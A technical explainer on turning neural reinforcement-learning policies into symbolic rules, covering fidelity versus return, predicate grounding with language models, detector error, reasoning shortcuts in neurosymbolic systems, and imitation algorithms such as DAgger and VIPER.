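# Extracting symbolic rules from neural policies, and why it breaks down in complex environments

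## What it means to turn a neural policy into rules

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A neural network usually picks the actions, and a person can tell almost nothing about what the agent will do next by reading the network's weights. Rule extraction is an attempt to replace all or part of that network with explicit statements (such as "if the agent holds the key, walk to the door") that a person can read, check and edit. Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s, first from networks that classify examples and later from networks that control elevators or play video games.

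### A small task and three rules that solve it

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state.

For example, an agent might have to pick up a key and open a locked door in the right-hand wall of a five-by-five grid of cells with no inner walls. The agent's starting cell, the key's cell and the door's row change between attempts. The state consists of the agent's position, the key's position (or that the agent already holds it) and the door's row, which gives 3,125 situations in which the agent has to act. It can step up, down, left or right, or choose "open". Stepping onto the key picks it up. Opening the door from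 the cell beside it while holding the key earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and everything else earns 0.

A policy is a function from what the agent observes to the action it takes, or to probabilities over actions. Here the agent observes the whole state; in harder tasks it sees only part of it and may need a memory. The measure of a policy is its return, the discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

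$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that opens the door with its ninth action gets $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. One that takes two extra steps gets about 0.35.

This decision list, an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides, solves the task from every starting position:

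1. If the agent holds the key and stands beside the door, open the door.
2. If the agent holds the key, step toward the door.
3. Otherwise, step toward the key.

"Step toward" means moving up or down until the rows match, then left or right. The order of the clauses matters because clause 2 applies wherever clause 1 does. If the two were swapped, an agent with the key would walk into the closed door forever.

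The list has three clauses only because somebody supplied the phrase "step toward", and it would have eight if written out in single steps. It also depends on predicates, which are statements about the state that are true or false, such as "the agent holds the key". Each predicate needs a grounding, a procedure that decides from raw observations whether it is true. Grounding only requires comparing numbers when the agent receives coordinates, but when it receives camera images, somebody has to build or train a detector, and the detector's mistakes affect every rule that uses it.

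### The forms a rule set can take

Decision lists are one format among several. The same room can illustrate the others.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Holding the key? If no, step toward it. If yes: beside the door? If yes, open; if no, step toward the door. |
| Decision list | If holding the key and beside the door, open; else if holding the key, step toward the door; else step toward the key. |
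| First-order clauses | open(D) ← holds(K), fits(K, D), beside(D) |
| Finite-state machine | In mode "fetch", step toward the key; picking it up switches the machine to mode "deliver". |
| Short program | while not holding(key): step_toward(key); while not beside(door): step_toward(door); open(door) |

The first-order clause has the action to the left of the arrow and its preconditions to the right. K and D are variables that range over objects, so the clause works unchanged in a room with six keys and four doors. A propositional rule instead tests fixed features, such as "the key's column is greater than 3", so adding a second key would require new features and new rules.

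Unlike a tree or a list, a finite-state machine has a memory, so the same view of the room can lead to different actions in different modes. Some researchers have converted recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, into Moore machines, a type of finite-state machine in which each mode has one fixed action. Trees are still the most common format for copying a trained network, used in 17 of the 34 such works in Saulières's survey.

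### Extracting rules, training rules, and running rules beside a network

People use "extraction" loosely, and it helps to keep three undertakings apart.

Extraction in the strict sense starts with a trained network. Distillation trains a rule-based policy, the student, to reproduce the decisions of the network, the teacher. Saulières calls the result a surrogate model. If the network still chooses the actions and the rules only describe it, the description is wrong in every state where the two differ. If the rules choose the actions instead, the network's choices no longer matter, only how well the rules perform the task.

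A rule-based policy trained from the start has no teacher network to copy. The learning algorithm searches directly over trees, clauses or programs (or trains a soft, adjustable version of them and hardens it at the end). The result is the policy itself, so there is no second model that might behave differently. Saulières lists 54 works of this kind and 34 that copy a network. The count of 54 overstates the interest in readable rules, because 20 of these works are hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy picks among low-level ones, and only 12 of those 20 concentrate on interpretability.

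A hybrid agent runs rules beside a network, and the two share the choice of action. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems that combine networks and symbols by which part helps the other. In the first group, the network picks out the relevant symbols, which narrows the symbolic reasoner's search. In the second, symbolic knowledge feeds a network that makes the final decision, and in the third, the two alternate. These categories cover more than hybrid agents in the sense used here, but the main difficulty with hybrids appears in the second group, where a person can understand every rule and still not know what the agent will do because the network makes the final decision.

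Some methods are borderline cases. In his survey, Saulières describes one by Verma and colleagues (2019) that repeatedly improves a neural policy and then projects it into the space of programs, so that the neural policy and the program develop together. He classifies it as a surrogate-model method, which seems defensible but not obvious.

### Why fidelity and return are different goals

Fidelity is the share of visited states in which the student and teacher choose the same action. It is simple to compute but easily mistaken for a measure of quality. The key-and-door room is small enough to show the difference between fidelity and quality by counting.

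Suppose the teacher is a network that behaves exactly like the three-clause list. The agent starts in column 1, row 1. The key is in column 4, row 3, and the door is in row 5. The teacher takes five steps to the key and three to the door, then opens it. These nine actions give a return of 0.43.

Student A copies the teacher, except that it moves sideways before moving up on its way to the key. It chooses differently in two of the nine states the teacher visits, so its fidelity is 78%. Its return equals the teacher's because its route is just as long. Student B copies the teacher except when it is beside the door with the key, where it steps right into the closed door instead of opening it. B matches the teacher in eight of the nine states, a fidelity of 89%, but its return is zero.

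Fidelity also depends on which policy's route is used to measure it. Along its own route, student A differs from the teacher in three of nine states, so its fidelity drops to 67%. Student B stays at the door, where its action differs from the teacher's at every step, so its fidelity along its own route falls toward zero the longer it runs.

Value functions give one way to distinguish disagreements between the rules and the neural policy that greatly reduce return from those that barely affect it. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. If two actions have nearly the same value, choosing one instead of the other should change the return very little.

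*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) studied a neural network that controlled four elevator cars in a simulated ten-storey building. Other researchers had trained the network for 60,000 hours of simulated time to decide whether a car should stop or continue. Craven recorded 16,623 of its decisions and used TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network to build a decision tree, to produce a tree with four internal nodes. The tree matched the network in 89.4% of states under the downward traffic that had supplied the training data, and in 90.8% and 91.9% under two mixed traffic patterns. Craven plotted the network's values for the two actions and found that the tree and the network disagreed almost entirely in states where those values were close.

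That is encouraging, but measuring passengers' waiting times under the tree's control would be stronger evidence. The values come from the network's own estimates, and they assume good decisions after the one being judged. That assumption fails for student B. Beside the door, opening it has a value of 1 and bumping into it has a value of 0.9, because the teacher would open it on the next move. B instead bumps into the door on every move and never opens it, so the gap of 0.1 understates the harm.

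In Craven's other example, the network predicted the Dollar-Mark exchange rate, and he asked the tree only whether the rate would rise or fall. Fidelity reached about 80% with the tree's first node and hardly changed as the tree grew, which he called disappointing. Yet trading on the tree's predictions over the 216 test days produced a profit curve close to the network's. He explained that most of the network's predictions clustered around zero, and the tree got the large movements right while missing the tiny ones. Fidelity of 80% was enough for trading in this case, but nobody could have known that from the fidelity figure alone.

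### Where the idea came from

The early work dealt with classifiers. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, wrote existing knowledge as rules, built a network from them, trained it on examples, and then extracted corrected rules from the weights. Their method assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off, so each unit can be written as rules by finding which sets of incoming links push it over its threshold. The number of possible sets doubles with each added link, and even a restricted search gave about 300 rules on each of two molecular biology problems. They therefore grouped links of similar weight and wrote rules of the form "if 3 of these 4 conditions hold", each of which replaces four ordinary rules. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used the network's outputs instead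 of its weights. Their algorithm, TREPAN, runs the network on artificial inputs, records the outputs, and expands a decision tree at whichever node promises the largest gain in fidelity, meaning agreement with the network. They measured accuracy separately. On heart-disease data, the extracted tree matched the network on 94.1% of test cases and was correct on 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. If copying a network gives a better tree than learning from the data alone, there is a reason to train the network first even when only the tree is needed.

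In relational reinforcement learning, the agent itself works with symbols. In *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Dzeroski et al. (2001) had an agent learn to plan in the blocks world, a toy domain of stacking blocks, without knowing in advance what its actions would do. Because it described situations by objects and the relations between them, it could abstract from a particular goal and reuse earlier learning in more complex situations. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) tried to get the objects from pixels. A small neural network located and typed the shapes on a screen, and a symbolic part learned how to act on them in a game where crosses earn a point and circles lose one. When the shapes were placed at random, about 70% of those the symbolic agent collected were crosses, while a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural agent that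 estimates action values, stayed near chance (50%) after 1,000 rounds of training. When the shapes were on a fixed grid, DQN reached 100% and the symbolic agent stayed at 70%. The symbolic agent considered only nearby objects, which sped up its learning but limited how good it could get. It learned a set of value tables for pairs of object types, which a person can trace but which are still fairly different from if-then rules.

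### What people wanted from rules

The oldest motive for extracting rules is to audit the network. Craven and Shavlik argued that designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions to be confident in it, and Towell and Shavlik had already criticized neural networks as a "black box" for the same reason. If the network stays in service, an auditor needs to know the rules' fidelity, meaning how often they agree with the network, and where they disagree.

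Verifying a policy means guaranteeing something about its behavior. Anyone reading the three-clause list can see that the agent never tries to open the door without the key, because only clause 1 leads to "open" and clause 1 requires the key. To guarantee the same for a network, we would have to test all 3,125 states or analyze the weights mathematically, and realistic tasks have far too many states to test. Garnelo and colleagues gave this as a reason why opaque agents are unsuitable where verifiability matters. However, a proof about the rules applies to the agent only if the rules choose its actions. Student B's rules could satisfy any number of safety conditions without ever opening the door.

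Correction has the same limit, because a person can rewrite a bad clause without changing the agent's behavior if a network still chooses its actions. In Towell and Shavlik's system, training also repaired incomplete rules that people had supplied.

Rules were also expected to transfer more easily than networks. Towell and Shavlik observed that what one network has learned is difficult to move into another network and almost impossible to move directly into a non-neural system. The symbolic agent of Garnelo and colleagues offers some support for using rules instead. After it trained only on the fixed grid, about 70% of the objects it collected on random layouts were still crosses. How well a rule transfers depends on its vocabulary. "Pick up any key that fits the door" makes sense in a new room, but "if the key's column is greater than 3, step right" probably does not.

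## Finding the symbols the rules are written in

The rules for the key-and-door room used predicates that somebody had already supplied. In a new environment, a person or program has to find suitable predicates before anyone can fit a rule. A trained network must already distinguish the situations that call for different actions, so its neurons seem like the natural place to look for predicates.

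### Why neurons make poor predicates

A neuron would be a good predicate if it were active exactly when one nameable thing was true. Training doesn't push a network toward this, because it adjusts the weights only to earn more reward. The same actions earn the same reward whether one neuron or fifty encode that the key is on the left, and whether or not those neurons also respond to the door. A single neuron's activation can therefore rise and fall for several unrelated reasons.

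Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, studied this in networks small enough to inspect neuron by neuron. Their policies balanced a pendulum, made a simulated "half cheetah" run, and kept a car in its lane using camera images. The researchers recorded the state of the world and each neuron's output during test runs, then trained one decision tree per neuron to predict the output from the state. Each path from a tree's root to a leaf is a list of threshold tests that must all hold, so it works as a small logic program for when the neuron gives that output. For the car, the tests are on its distance from the lane center and its heading error. Because a deployed robot may not have access to the true state, a second model predicts the path from the neuron's output.

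Some neurons were fairly easy to interpret. One in the running policy followed the phases of the gait, and another peaked when the cheetah was about to trip or flip forward. But the gait neuron's tree had separate branches for stance, flight, lift-off and touchdown, so you can't tell which of these is happening just from the neuron being active.

Wang and colleagues measured how far a behavior spreads over several neurons. They took the information that the best-matching neuron carries about the behavior, subtracted what the second-best carries, and divided by the total uncertainty about the behavior. The result would be 1 if one neuron carried all the information and the others none. The best of six architectures, a compact design called a neural circuit policy, scored 0.37 on the pendulum, 0.22 on running and 0.39 on driving. The other five scored between 0.14 and 0.31. They also scored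 how closely each neuron is tied to a single behavior, and every architecture got above 0.9. But this score averages over all behaviors, so it can be high even for a neuron tied to more than one. A neuron tied equally to two behaviors out of twenty, and to no others, would still get about 0.95 (ignoring a correction for overlap between behaviors).

People chose the variables in these logic programs, the joint angles and lane positions that the trees test, and the network only determined which combinations mattered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such variables may not be expressive enough to capture what the policy has learned.

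### Getting predicates from outside the network

The most direct method is to have a person write a test for each predicate. This works well in a room with one key, but the same predicate needs different tests in different environments. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, being left of a ladder is only useful on the same platform, so the test has to check height too. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, only the horizontal position matters. In Skiing, the test has to find the next pair of flags and compare the skier's position with the midpoint between them. An expert has to write new tests for every game, and experts sometimes get them wrong. One hand-written test for "close to an enemy" in Seaquest gave almost the same truth value wherever the enemy was.

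All these tests take as input an object-centric state, which is a list of objects with their positions and properties. For Atari games, a tool called OCAtari reads this list from the game's memory. A robot with a camera has no such memory, so it depends on a trained object detector.

In a network with a concept bottleneck, the first part predicts a fixed list of named concepts from the image, and the second part computes the action from those predictions alone. People can inspect the predicted concepts, which has helped researchers find faults in trained agents. However, the first part learns the intended concepts only if somebody labels many images with their true values. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of systems that combine networks with logic, point out that such labels can be expensive and that people usually train these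 systems without them. Somebody also has to choose the list of concepts, and the design provides no way to tell what is missing from it.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can do much of this work. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a system called iTRACE that uses such models in three steps:

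1. GPT-4o looks at example frames and lists the features that matter for acting. For Skiing, it listed the positions of the next gate, the closest tree and the skier, plus the skier's horizontal speed.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code that computes these features from the output of a segmentation model, which divides the image into regions. The researchers asked for the code 50 times and kept the version whose outputs agreed with the largest number of others.
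3. A small network learns to copy the code from 7,000 images. It is about 20,000 times faster, and without it a single training run would take weeks.

In Skiing, a grid world and a highway simulator, a tree trained on these features did better than an ordinary network trained on the same features, and came close to a network trained on the raw images. That is decent indirect evidence that the features were good enough for those tasks. The direct evidence is weaker. For yes-or-no features, the small network usually agreed with the code on more than 95% of images, but that doesn't measure how often the code was right. In some Skiing frames, the segmentation labelled the skier as decoration, or decoration as part of the skier. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, but someone would still have to check their labels.

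### Learning what "left of" means by playing

GRAIL, a method from Shindo and colleagues that extends the hybrid agent BlendRL, learns the groundings from the game itself. Each spatial predicate has its own small network, which takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, divided by the screen's width and height, and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. Because the network uses distances instead of absolute positions, the truth value does not change when both objects move together.

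Reward alone gives these networks little reason to match their names, so GRAIL adds a hint. A large language model writes a short Python function for each predicate, based on a description of the game. During training, GRAIL compares the learned predicate with this function at every point of a 49-by-49 grid of distances and adds the mismatch, $L_{\text{CA}}$, to the quantity that training minimizes:

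$$L = L_{\text{BlendRL}} + \left(1 - \gamma_{\text{CA}}\,\frac{t}{T}\right) c_{\text{CA}}\, L_{\text{CA}}$$

Here $c_{\text{CA}}$ sets how strongly the hint counts, $t$ is the current training step, and $T$ is the last one. The hint's weight falls to zero by the end of training if $\gamma_{\text{CA}} = 1$ and stays constant if $\gamma_{\text{CA}} = 0$.

Training has two stages because of a circular problem: the agent cannot tell which rules are useful until the predicates mean something, and the predicates only get feedback through the rules. In the first stage, the researchers removed the enemies, switched off the neural policy, fixed the weights of the rules and rewarded only major achievements such as reaching the top platform. These are the average returns in that simplified setting, with two figures where they tried both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the source of the hint:

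| Source of the predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's hand-written tests | 3683 | 983 | not reported |
| Language model's functions, unchanged | 1112 / 910 | 783 / 559 | −5171 / −5388 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1280 | 953 | −5086 |
| Learned from reward and hint (GRAIL) | 3540 / 3625 | 874 / 981 | −5253 / −5021 |
| None (neural policy) | 1045 | 453 | −5492 |

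The result is impressive in Kangaroo, where the language model's functions and reward each do poorly alone but together nearly match the expert. In the other two games, the hint made hardly any difference to the return. With three training runs per entry, the gap between 953 and 981 in Seaquest is too small to interpret.

In the second stage, Shindo and colleagues brought the enemies back, kept the predicates frozen, and trained a neural policy alongside the rules. They measured completed goals as well as return. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return (8155, against 5925 with hand-written predicates) but reached the top only 0.79 times per attempt, against 3.48 with hand-written predicates. In Seaquest, the agent with hand-written predicates had a return of 4706 but never completed a rescue of all six divers. GRAIL with GPT-4o completed 1.05 rescues per attempt, but its return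 was only 334, far below the plain neural policy's 2216. Neither set of predicates is clearly better on these numbers.

In Skiing, GRAIL's learned version of "left of the flag" came to mean roughly "left of the flag and still uphill of it", because the skier has to steer before reaching the gate. In Kangaroo, performance improved as the predicates moved away from the language model's functions. Shindo and colleagues interpret this as adaptation to the game, which seems right for the flags. But they also found cases in Kangaroo where "left of the ladder" was true for a ladder on a different platform, and where "on the ladder" was skewed toward the top platform even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earned such a large reward. Nothing in the loss function separates useful adaptation from this sort of drift. GRAIL also learns only the groundings, and has to be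 given the list of predicates, the rules and the objects' positions.

### The least error that any rules can reach

A missing predicate limits fidelity, however well the rules are fitted. Suppose the predicates in the key-and-door room cover whether the agent holds the key and whether the key is in the agent's row, but not whether the key is to the left or right. When the agent doesn't hold the key and the key is in its row, the teacher steps left in some states and right in others. Any rule written with these predicates must choose the same action in all of those states.

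To make this precise, let a cell be the set of states in which every predicate has the same truth value. Let $m(c)$ be the share of all visits that fall in cell $c$, and $m(c,a)$ the share that fall in $c$ and in which the teacher takes action $a$. If the student always takes action $a$ in the cell, it disagrees with the teacher on $m(c) - m(c,a)$ of the visits. That is smallest when $a$ is the teacher's most common action there. The student can choose separately for each cell, so its least possible disagreement is

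$$\sum_{c} \left[\, m(c) - \max_{a} m(c,a) \,\right]$$

Suppose the teacher visits the cell 100 times, going left on 60 visits and right on 40. A student that always goes left disagrees with the teacher on 40 visits. A student that goes left at random 60% of the time does worse, disagreeing on $0.4 \times 60 + 0.6 \times 40 = 48$ visits on average. If the teacher makes 1,000 visits across all cells, this cell alone caps fidelity at 96%, even if the student matches the teacher everywhere else.

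Only another predicate can lower the floor. Adding "the key is to the left" splits the cell into one with 60 visits, where the action is always left, and one with 40, where it is always right, so the floor drops to zero. Adding a predicate never raises the floor, since each new cell lies inside an old one. But it creates more cells, up to $2^k$ with $k$ predicates, and usually requires more rules to cover them. With enough predicates, every recorded state ends up alone in its cell and the estimated floor is zero, but that estimate may not hold for states the teacher has not visited yet.

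The floor applies to fidelity on the teacher's own route. It does not directly limit return, because left and right may be equally good in that cell. They are not in this example, because a student that always goes left will never get a key on its right. The floor is still worth computing before fitting, because it only takes a table of predicate values and teacher actions. If it is 20%, the effort should go into finding predicates.

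### How detector errors add up

The calculation above assumes that the predicates are always right. Suppose the detector for "the key is to the left" is wrong 10% of the time, whichever side the key is on. Of the 60 visits in which the teacher goes left, 54 land in the correct cell and 6 in the other one. Of the 40 in which it goes right, 36 land in the correct cell and 4 in the other one. The floor for these visits is now $4 + 6 = 10$ out of 100, so this noisy predicate still recovers most of the loss.

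Rules usually test several conditions at once. Suppose each condition has a detector that is right 95% of the time, and the detectors' errors are independent. For a rule with four conditions, all four detectors are right in $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of states. For a rule with ten, all are right in about 60%. To get four conditions right together 95% of the time, each detector would need to be about 98.7% accurate.

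If four detectors are each right 95% of the time, all four are right together in at least 80% of frames, however their errors are related, because at most 20% of frames can contain an error. Independent errors would give about 81%, which is close to this worst case. The best case is 95%, when all four fail in the same frames. Real detectors probably fall somewhere between. For example, if the segmentation loses the skier, every predicate that mentions the skier is likely to fail at once. In iTRACE's grid world, the small network agreed with the code on each of three yes-or-no features in 97.2% to 97.9% of images. If the errors were independent and the code were always right, all three features would be right together in about 93% of images.

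A misread condition does not always change the action. If a rule needs four conditions to be true and two are false, the rule still correctly stays off when one of them is misread. But the chance of at least one misreading grows with the number of decisions. If an agent has an 81% chance of reading every condition correctly at each step, and errors are independent between steps, only about 16% of nine-step attempts would be free of misread conditions. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. An agent that bumps into a wall can try again, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them.

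### Symbols that do not mean what their names say

Detector errors at least show up as wrong actions. But a system can also act correctly while its symbols mean something other than their names suggest, in which case the explanation is false even though the rules and the score look right.

This can happen in a concept bottleneck through concept leakage. The bottleneck is supposed to pass on only the named concepts, but their values are usually decimals, which can carry extra information. For example, a bottleneck for the key-and-door room might have no concept for the door's row. Training could settle on an output of 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 or 0.99 for "holds the key", depending on which of the five rows the door is in. A person would read all five values as "true", but the second half of the network can use the differences to steer the agent to the door. Anyone reading the concepts would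 then conclude that the agent went up because it was holding the key.

Leakage also hides the error floor. A missing predicate should reduce the agent's performance, but leakage can compensate for it, so nobody notices that the predicate is missing. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second half prevents this leakage, and performance then drops to what the named concepts can support. Even then, a concept that rarely matters for the task can end up representing something else entirely.

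Marconato and colleagues call that kind of failure a reasoning shortcut, in which the system predicts the right labels, consistent with its rules, but grounds its concepts incorrectly. In their main example, a car has the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and it learns from dashcam images labelled only "stop" or "go". If the concept "red light" is active whenever there is a pedestrian, the car still stops every time it should, so training doesn't correct the mistake, even with more data of the same kind.

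The shortcut starts causing errors when the rules change. If a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the car will drive on even when there is one, because it classifies the pedestrian as a red light. The shortcut therefore undermines two of the main reasons for wanting rules, which were to correct and verify a policy. A proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" doesn't guarantee that it stops for actual pedestrians, because the symbol may have come to mean something else.

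*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these mistakes to symmetries in the constraints. If swapping two concepts leaves every answer the same, the answers cannot distinguish them. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds that a rule of the form "if P then Q" holds automatically when P is false, so a network can satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, brake" by never detecting a pedestrian. This is mostly a danger when the rules provide most of the training signal.

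Some tasks leave more room for shortcuts than others. One standard test is adding handwritten digits. Suppose the only training examples are a 4 and a 5 that sum to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that sum to 5. A network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. The ambiguity disappears if the training data include every pair of digits and one network processes each image separately. Only two zeros sum to 0, which identifies the zero, then 0 + 1 = 1 identifies the one, and so on. But if the task is to say whether two bits differ, swapping 0 and 1 never changes an answer, so no amount of data can remove the ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues also report a general result by Yang and colleagues (2024). If the rules leave enough ambiguity about the concepts and the network can represent any mapping, then some network predicts every label correctly with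 arbitrarily bad concepts.

Most of this theory concerns systems that predict labels, not agents that act. Agents may be somewhat better protected against such errors, because a rule such as "go right if left of the ladder" leads the player away from the ladder if "left" and "right" are swapped, which lowers the reward. But reward only discourages errors that reduce it. Shindo and colleagues warn that an agent could still swap the two, and the agents that misplaced ladders in Kangaroo still earned reasonable returns.

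### What can be done about it

The surest remedy is to label the concepts, but that is the work people were trying to avoid. Labelling only a few examples takes less work. The label 10 in the digit task fits nine pairs, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) breaks the tie with one labelled image per digit, so that the network must choose the pair whose labelled images best match the inputs. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, also compare each input with a handful of labelled examples, and report significantly better concepts on two synthetic tasks and a dashcam driving dataset. This seems like the most practical option at present, and it should work best for things that look much the same each time, as digits do. A handful of labelled pedestrians will not cover all the ways pedestrians can look, and a relation such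 as "left of" in Kangaroo has no typical appearance.

GRAIL replaces the labelled examples with functions generated by a language model, which cost almost nothing. Shindo and colleagues caution that a fundamentally wrong function could mislead early learning, and they did not test deliberately corrupted functions.

Changing the rules or the tasks can also help. If the car has to learn another task in which pedestrians and red lights require different actions, it can no longer treat them as interchangeable. This works only if such a task exists and someone has noticed the ambiguity.

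Another approach, described in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), aims for a system that spreads its confidence evenly over all the concept assignments that the data cannot separate. A person would then at least know which symbols not to trust. Common designs cannot do this because they predict each concept independently. If an image contains either a pedestrian or a red light, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to there being neither, which means "go". Training penalizes that, so the network commits to one of the two with no evidence for it.

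Checking for shortcuts is easier than preventing them. Somebody labels a sample of states and compares each predicate's value with its label. A simulator's true state provides these labels with little effort, so there is little excuse for reporting only the return. But labeling camera images from the real world costs money. Marconato and colleagues review ten mitigation strategies and conclude that finding an effective one without a significant annotation cost is still an open problem.

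## Fitting rules to a trained policy and measuring the loss

Once the predicates exist, any algorithm that learns trees or rules from labelled examples can fit the rules, using states as the examples and the teacher's actions as the labels. Unlike a classifier's answers, though, the student's actions affect which states it sees next, so one mistake may lead it to states that its training examples never covered.

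### Adding the states that the student reaches

The usual remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used it to train agents that steered a car in a racing game and played Super Mario Bros. For extracting rules, the procedure is:

1. Run the teacher and record the states it visits.
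2. Query the teacher for its action in each of these states.
3. Fit a tree or a rule list to the resulting pairs.
4. Run this student and record the states it visits.
5. Query the teacher in those states too, and add the new pairs to the old ones.
6. Fit a new student to the whole collection and go back to step 4.

After a fixed number of rounds, keep the student that did best in test runs.

Student B, which never opens the door in the key-and-door room, shows what the later rounds add. After step 2, the door state is one example in nine, so an algorithm that favours short lists could get it wrong with little penalty. If student B then runs for 100 steps, it spends 92 of them at the door, and the teacher labels each one "open". The door state now makes up 93 of the 109 examples, so a rule list that gets it wrong cannot fit the data well.

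The later rounds also cover states the teacher never visits. If every recorded attempt starts below the key's row, the records contain no downward steps, and a student that overshoots the row has no example of how to return.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, compared one-time fitting with DAgger on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Rule lists fitted once to the teacher's own states scored between −467 and −240 and almost never landed. Finer thresholds raised their agreement with the teacher on held-out states, but they kept crashing. With DAgger, the score rose from −201 with the coarsest thresholds to 155 with the finest, compared with 221 for the teacher. The two procedures scored nearly the same on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum and small errors tend to correct themselves.

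DAgger needs a teacher that can choose an action in any state. A neural network can do this with little computation, though its choices may be poor in states it never met during training. DAgger also has to run bad student policies to find out which states they reach, which is safe in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real road.

### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which runs the same loop but draws a new training set from the collected states before each fit. The chance of drawing a state is proportional to a weight, which *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to several agents, writes as

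$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_{a} Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the return the teacher expects from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return it expects if it first takes action $a$ in that state. If the teacher always takes the action with the highest value, the weight is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions.

Suppose there are two actions, with values of 10 and 9.9 in one state and 10 and 0 in another. The weights are 0.1 and 10, so if both states are visited equally often, the second appears about 100 times as often in the new training set. A small tree has few branches, and the weighting directs them to states where the wrong action loses a lot of value.

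The weight depends on the worst action, even if the student would never take it. A state whose actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 0 gets a weight of 10, although a student that only confuses the first two actions loses at most 0.1 there.

A small gap can still add up to a large loss if the student repeats the mistake. Bastani and colleagues prove that the student's total loss equals the sum of the value it gives up at each step along its own route. For student B, each bump into the door gives up 0.1. The bumps begin with the ninth action and never stop, so with a discount factor of 0.9 they add up to

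$$0.9^8 \times 0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

which is the teacher's entire return. VIPER therefore needs both of its parts. The weights measure the cost of a single mistake, and the DAgger loop reveals how often the student makes it.

DAgger's theoretical guarantees do not carry over to trees, because they require a kind of learning algorithm that doesn't exist for trees. VIPER uses CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one split at a time, and Bastani and colleagues describe this as a heuristic. When a network outputs action probabilities but no action values, as many do, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of the value. The weight then measures how confident the network is, which may differ from how much the choice of action matters.

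The evidence that the weighting helps is mixed. Vos and Verwer (2023) report in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* that VIPER generates much smaller trees than DAgger. In Garrido-Merchán's tests on Acrobot and CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), the weighted trees scored about the same as unweighted trees from the same loop. But his teachers had no action values, so he used a looser version of VIPER's weighting, based on the gap between the network's two highest action scores in each state.

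### Growing a rule list one clause at a time

CART produces trees, so a decision list needs a different algorithm. Greedy clause induction starts with an empty list and all the collected states. It tries actions with various conditions and keeps the clause that covers many visits while matching the teacher on most of them. It then sets aside the states that clause covers and repeats the search on the rest. A default clause at the end handles whatever is left. In Garrido-Merchán's version, a clause can contain a variable for the direction of movement, so one clause covers "step toward the key" for all four directions. The algorithm never revises a clause, so a poor early choice affects every clause after it.

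Some of the teacher's choices are arbitrary. If going up and going right are equally good, the network still has to pick one, and a rule learner will spend clauses on reproducing the pick. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, avoid this by labelling each state with a set of acceptable actions. They adapted CN2, an older rule learner, to score a candidate rule by

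$$\frac{\hat{E}}{E}\left(\frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{E}} - \frac{P}{E}\right)$$

where $E$ is the number of states, $\hat{E}$ the number that the rule covers, $P$ the number in which the rule's action is acceptable, and $\hat{P}$ the number of those that the rule covers. The first factor rewards wide coverage. The second rewards a rule whose action is acceptable more often in the states it covers than it is overall.

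For example, suppose only "right" is acceptable in 25 of 100 states, only "up" in another 25, and both in the remaining 50. A rule that predicts "right" in exactly the 75 states where "right" is acceptable scores $0.75 \times (1 - 0.75) \approx 0.19$. If a coin toss had picked a single label for each of the 50 tied states, the same rule would match the label in only about 50 of those 75 states and score $0.75 \times (0.67 - 0.50) \approx 0.13$. The learner would then keep adding rules to fit the coin tosses.

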